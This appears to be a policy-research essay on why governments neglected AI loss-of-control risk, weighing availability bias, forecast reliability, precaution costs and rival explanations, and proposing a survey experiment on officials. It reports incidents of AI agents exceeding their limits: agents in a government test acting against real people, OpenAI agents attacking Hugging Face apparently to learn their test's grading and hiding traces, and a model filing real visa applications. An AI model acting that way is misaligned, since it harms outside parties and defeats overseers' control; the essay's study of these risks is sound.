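The reaction had some features of an availability cascade. Legislators who knew little about AI could reasonably take their lead from researchers who knew more. Some may also have been protecting their reputations. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender, but only anonymously, that Coxon was wrong and that people with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save their staff from having to learn about the subject. Trump and Johnson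 voiced their doubts openly, so any pressure to sound alarmed was probably stronger among Democrats.

The AI Security Institute is the clearest case of an incident changing what officials did. After AI agents in a test run by its own officials acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October, less than two months after reporting the incident, it was able to resume most of its testing. It could make these changes without a new law, another party's votes or the companies' agreement.

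## Is the neglect a bias, or are there better explanations?

A bias is an error, so anyone who calls officials biased for neglecting loss of control over AI has to say what the officials should have done instead. The usual standard is to rank risks by expected harm, which requires a probability for each risk. Some critics say that nobody has a usable probability for loss of control, and that officials who put misuse first have made no mistake.

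### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They considered the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and thought all of them failed.

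Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as insurers do when they use the records of similar drivers to estimate a driver's chance of a crash. But no past event resembles extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, though these provide very little evidence about whether anyone could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

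Forecasters can also calculate a risk from theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to larger ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI.

That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in methods that improve predictions of world events. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organizers offered money for succeeding, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

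Narayanan and Kapoor showed why a forecaster's good record isn't enough reason to trust their estimates for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two will disagree on only 1% of questions, and only slightly. With one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart. A forecaster could therefore rate a one-in-a-million danger at 1% and still have an excellent record.

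They concluded that a government can't use a guess to justify costly restrictions to the people who bear them. They recommended measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. They thought restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they opposed it.

A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that forecasts let people check who has predicted AI progress accurately. An accurate record is a good reason to listen to those people about next year's models, but it doesn't show that they can judge the chance of extinction.

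The argument about probabilities also can't explain why misuse should come first. The worst kinds of misuse are unprecedented too, so unreliable probabilities would justify doing little about them as well.

### Knowing the odds and knowing nothing

A single probability can hide how much someone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how ignorant they are.

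Two experts might both put the probability at 25%. If one gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0, she thinks she knows the odds. If the other gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, he has almost no evidence either way, and his 25% is only the ratio between two scraps of it:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%

Officials who believe the first expert have to decide whether to accept a one-in-four chance, while those who believe the second should mostly fund research.

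This suggests a standard for bias that doesn't require an agreed probability. Officials make a mistake if they treat a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence of safety. The availability heuristic would produce this mistake. An official who says nobody knows how serious the danger is, and funds research to find out, has not made this mistake.

### Why misuse might deserve more attention

Governments may also have put misuse first because they know more about it and can do more to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor support this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that an AI model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so the best defences are outside the model, in spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological weapons, they recommend screening purchases. Such defences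 also stop attackers who don't use AI, so they are worth having however capable AI becomes.

They said the most speculative risk they discussed was a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that acts against its developer's or user's intent. By "speculative", they meant that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the question. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tries to steal them. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave such a system an important job.

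This argument is persuasive for systems that fail openly. A system that behaved well in small jobs and badly in large ones would pass the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and say developers can detect it, partly with AI's help, but they don't show that detection will keep up.

They also point out that defences against human attackers would work against a misaligned AI system. A hospital that secures its computers against criminals also makes them harder for an escaped AI to break into. Governments have therefore done somewhat more about a sudden loss of control than their laws on the subject suggest. This doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any break-in.

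### Precaution without good odds

An official may not need an accurate probability to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. It pays if

chance of disaster × damage × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a loss of control would cause $10 trillion in damage, roughly the economic cost of Covid-19 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). The table compares two imaginary measures.

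| Measure | Cost per year | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and incident reports | $500 million | 10% | 0.05% |
| A halt to frontier development | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |

An official who can't tell whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 10% should pay for the inspections and reject the halt in either case. If the damage were a hundred times greater, the halt would be worthwhile at any yearly chance above 0.2%, and the official would have to know which estimate was right. That the probabilities are unreliable is therefore a much better objection to expensive measures than to cheap ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad can justify any cost this way, however small the chance.

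Economists have developed more formal arguments for precaution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Martin Weitzman and by Christian Gollier and colleagues to argue that deep uncertainty about a catastrophe calls for strong precautions. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a condition for preferring a familiar option to one that might bring nasty surprises. In simplified form, a decision-maker multiplies the weight given to outcomes nobody has thought of by how much worse the unfamiliar option could be in them. If the result exceeds what the unfamiliar option gains in the outcomes people can list, the decision-maker prefers the familiar option. But people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe will probably disagree about that weight too.

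Officials often say they need evidence before they regulate. When Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he said that rules had to be based on empirical evidence. If that means waiting for evidence from a first catastrophe, the rules would come too late to prevent it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect unprecedented harms and makes evidence harder to gather.

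They distinguished rules about what developers may build from rules about how they work, such as requirements to register large models or report incidents. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a required nutrition label is the second. Thin evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels, because they produce information that companies may otherwise keep to themselves. Microsoft never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in February 2023, and lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers that could later come up in court.

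Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI risks and checked which governments had adopted them by February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute for AI. Most of the other measures only require documents, so weak evidence of risk is a poor reason not to adopt them.

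The psychological account doesn't easily explain this difference either. Europeans and Americans presumably judge risks by what they can recall in much the same way, so something else must explain most of it. The measures also covered AI risks in general, so the count doesn't show that anyone neglected loss of control in particular.

### What the evidence of 2026 changed

Some prominent sceptics changed their position after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They now want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, investment in ways of controlling agents, and standards for how AI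 companies are run.

They still think that AI agents' misbehaviour becomes visible while it is far from causing serious harm. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test was being graded, and they hid their traces badly. If later systems are equally clumsy, governments will have time to learn from small incidents. But people only hear about the agents that get caught, so we would expect the known cases to be clumsy even if other agents hid successfully.

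Reports of smaller incidents have increased too. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has British government funding, recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, so most were probably minor. It may have risen because more people were using agents, or because news about Hugging Face led them to look harder for incidents.

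There is now evidence of AI systems escaping their limits, but officials can still say nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former insiders testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was, as Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

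So by late 2026, a government that had adopted none of the cheap measures was making a mistake by both camps' standards, but it is unclear whether refusing to halt AI development was a mistake.

### Four rival explanations

Officials could make that mistake for reasons unrelated to recall or dread. The rival explanations are useful only if they predict something the psychological account doesn't.

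If officials neglected AI risks because the evidence was weak, they should respond as readily to a test result as to a dramatic event that provides no more evidence. The psychological account predicts a much bigger response to the dramatic event. One case from October fits the evidence explanation. Anthropic disclosed that a model, told to fill out a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which were processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for it. Three agencies published voluntary practices the day after the task force's first formal meeting, so they had probably drafted them earlier. The September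 reaction in Congress fits the psychological account better, because many members spoke up after a resignation that came with no new test results.

Officials may instead believe in the danger but not know what to do about it. If so, we would expect them to act soon after experts agree on a measure, even if nothing alarming has happened recently. The psychological account predicts that they will delay until an alarming event. Researchers have begun to suggest measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) proposes five severity levels for loss of control, modelled on the warning systems that intelligence agencies already use. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments monitor and adapt, as Dutch flood planners do, instead of waiting for good predictions. But a lack of remedies can't be the whole explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan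 say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that nobody had required OpenAI to use them.

If rivalry between states explains the neglect, officials should act wherever a rule wouldn't weaken their position against China. They should also become more willing to regulate when they learn that China is further behind, even though this makes the danger no easier to picture. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. An escaped AI system might not stay in one country, so the incentive to be careful could be weaker. Rivalry helps explain why policymakers addressed misuse first, since screening DNA orders doesn't slow down anyone's AI research. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted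 that companies still decided how, when and what to report after an incident. Rivalry explains this less well, because mandatory reports would hardly have helped China.

The last rival explanation is industry influence. If it is right, rules the largest companies accept will pass before rules they oppose, whichever danger is more frightening, and legislators who depend more on those companies will be more reluctant to regulate. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier debates, including one in 1965 in which a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that it didn't disclose, though this doesn't make the article wrong. Companies can also influence regulators by supplying most of the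 technical information, a danger that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls information capture. California's record fits this explanation quite well. Newsom vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed another a year later that mostly required documents. No AI disaster had happened in between, so the memory of one can't explain the change.

However, industry influence can be used to explain almost anything. It could explain silence about the danger, because companies want to avoid rules, or alarm, because alarm makes their products sound powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

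### Does the psychological account explain everything after the fact?

Critics can make the same complaint about risk psychology. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written for The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein used availability to explain why some people in New Orleans had ignored warnings about Hurricane Katrina, because they remembered earlier warnings that had come to nothing. He then recommended using availability to correct the problem, since people who are reminded of real disasters take more precautions. He also accepted that people can overreact.

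Dread has the same problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, policymakers facing uncertainty and high stakes may take a "better safe than sorry" approach and act too quickly. Numbness to large numbers would instead lead them to do too little.

Sunstein's two uses of availability are consistent if we know which examples people have in mind. We would expect someone who remembers false alarms to stay at home after a warning, and someone who remembers drowned neighbours to leave. To test the account, researchers have to record those examples before the warning arrives, predict how each person will respond, and specify what result would count against the account. For AI, the clearest prediction is that a vivid story will change what officials believe even when it adds no information.

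### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this on 1,600 American officials, split equally among state legislators, congressional staff, civil servants and military officers. They should choose names at random from directories and describe the study as being about public risks in general, so that the study doesn't mainly attract people who already work on AI.

A week before the experiment, each official would have one minute to name past cases of several dangers, including AI systems acting without orders, and would then say how easy this was. The two steps would be a week apart because struggling to find examples might change the officials' answers in the experiment. In the experiment, each official would read a one-page briefing about a possible attack on a city's water supply. The briefing would have six parts, and a computer would choose one of two versions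 of each part.

| Part of the briefing | Version A | Version B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An AI system acting without orders | Criminals using AI | Culprit |
| Presentation | A table of test results | The same table and a vivid account of one failed test | Recall and imaginability |
| Results | Safeguards failed in 2 of 100 tests | Safeguards failed in 20 of 100 tests | Weak evidence |
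| Remedy | Experts disagree about what to do | Experts agree on one measure | No agreed remedy |
| Other countries | Only the United States would adopt the rule | China would adopt it too | Rivalry |
| Companies | The largest AI companies oppose the rule | They support it | Industry influence |

This gives 2⁶, or 64, different briefings, each with about 25 readers. Every comparison would still use the whole sample, because 800 officials would read each version of a part.

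The study should measure belief, ranking and action separately. Officials would estimate the chance of such an attack within ten years, then divide $100 million among this danger and four familiar ones. Finally, they could sign up for a real meeting with engineers who work on the problem, which would take an hour of their time.

The explanations predict different patterns across these measures. If recall and imaginability matter, the vivid account should raise officials' estimates of how likely the attack is, even though it describes a failure already counted in the table. If weak evidence is the obstacle, 20 failures should raise the estimates much more than 2, and the vivid account should add little. An agreed remedy, a matching Chinese rule or the companies' support should make officials more willing to spend money or attend the meeting without changing those estimates.

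With 800 officials in each group, the study would probably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points in the share who put the chance above 10%. But testing whether the story mattered more for an AI system than for criminals splits the sample into four groups of 400, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more.

Some of the rival explanations are also hard to reproduce in a written scenario. Reading a sentence about what companies want is very different from years of receiving donations and meeting lobbyists, so a weak effect from that sentence wouldn't rule out industry influence. To test it properly, researchers would also have to compare legislators' votes on AI bills with the money they had received and the number of AI jobs in their districts.
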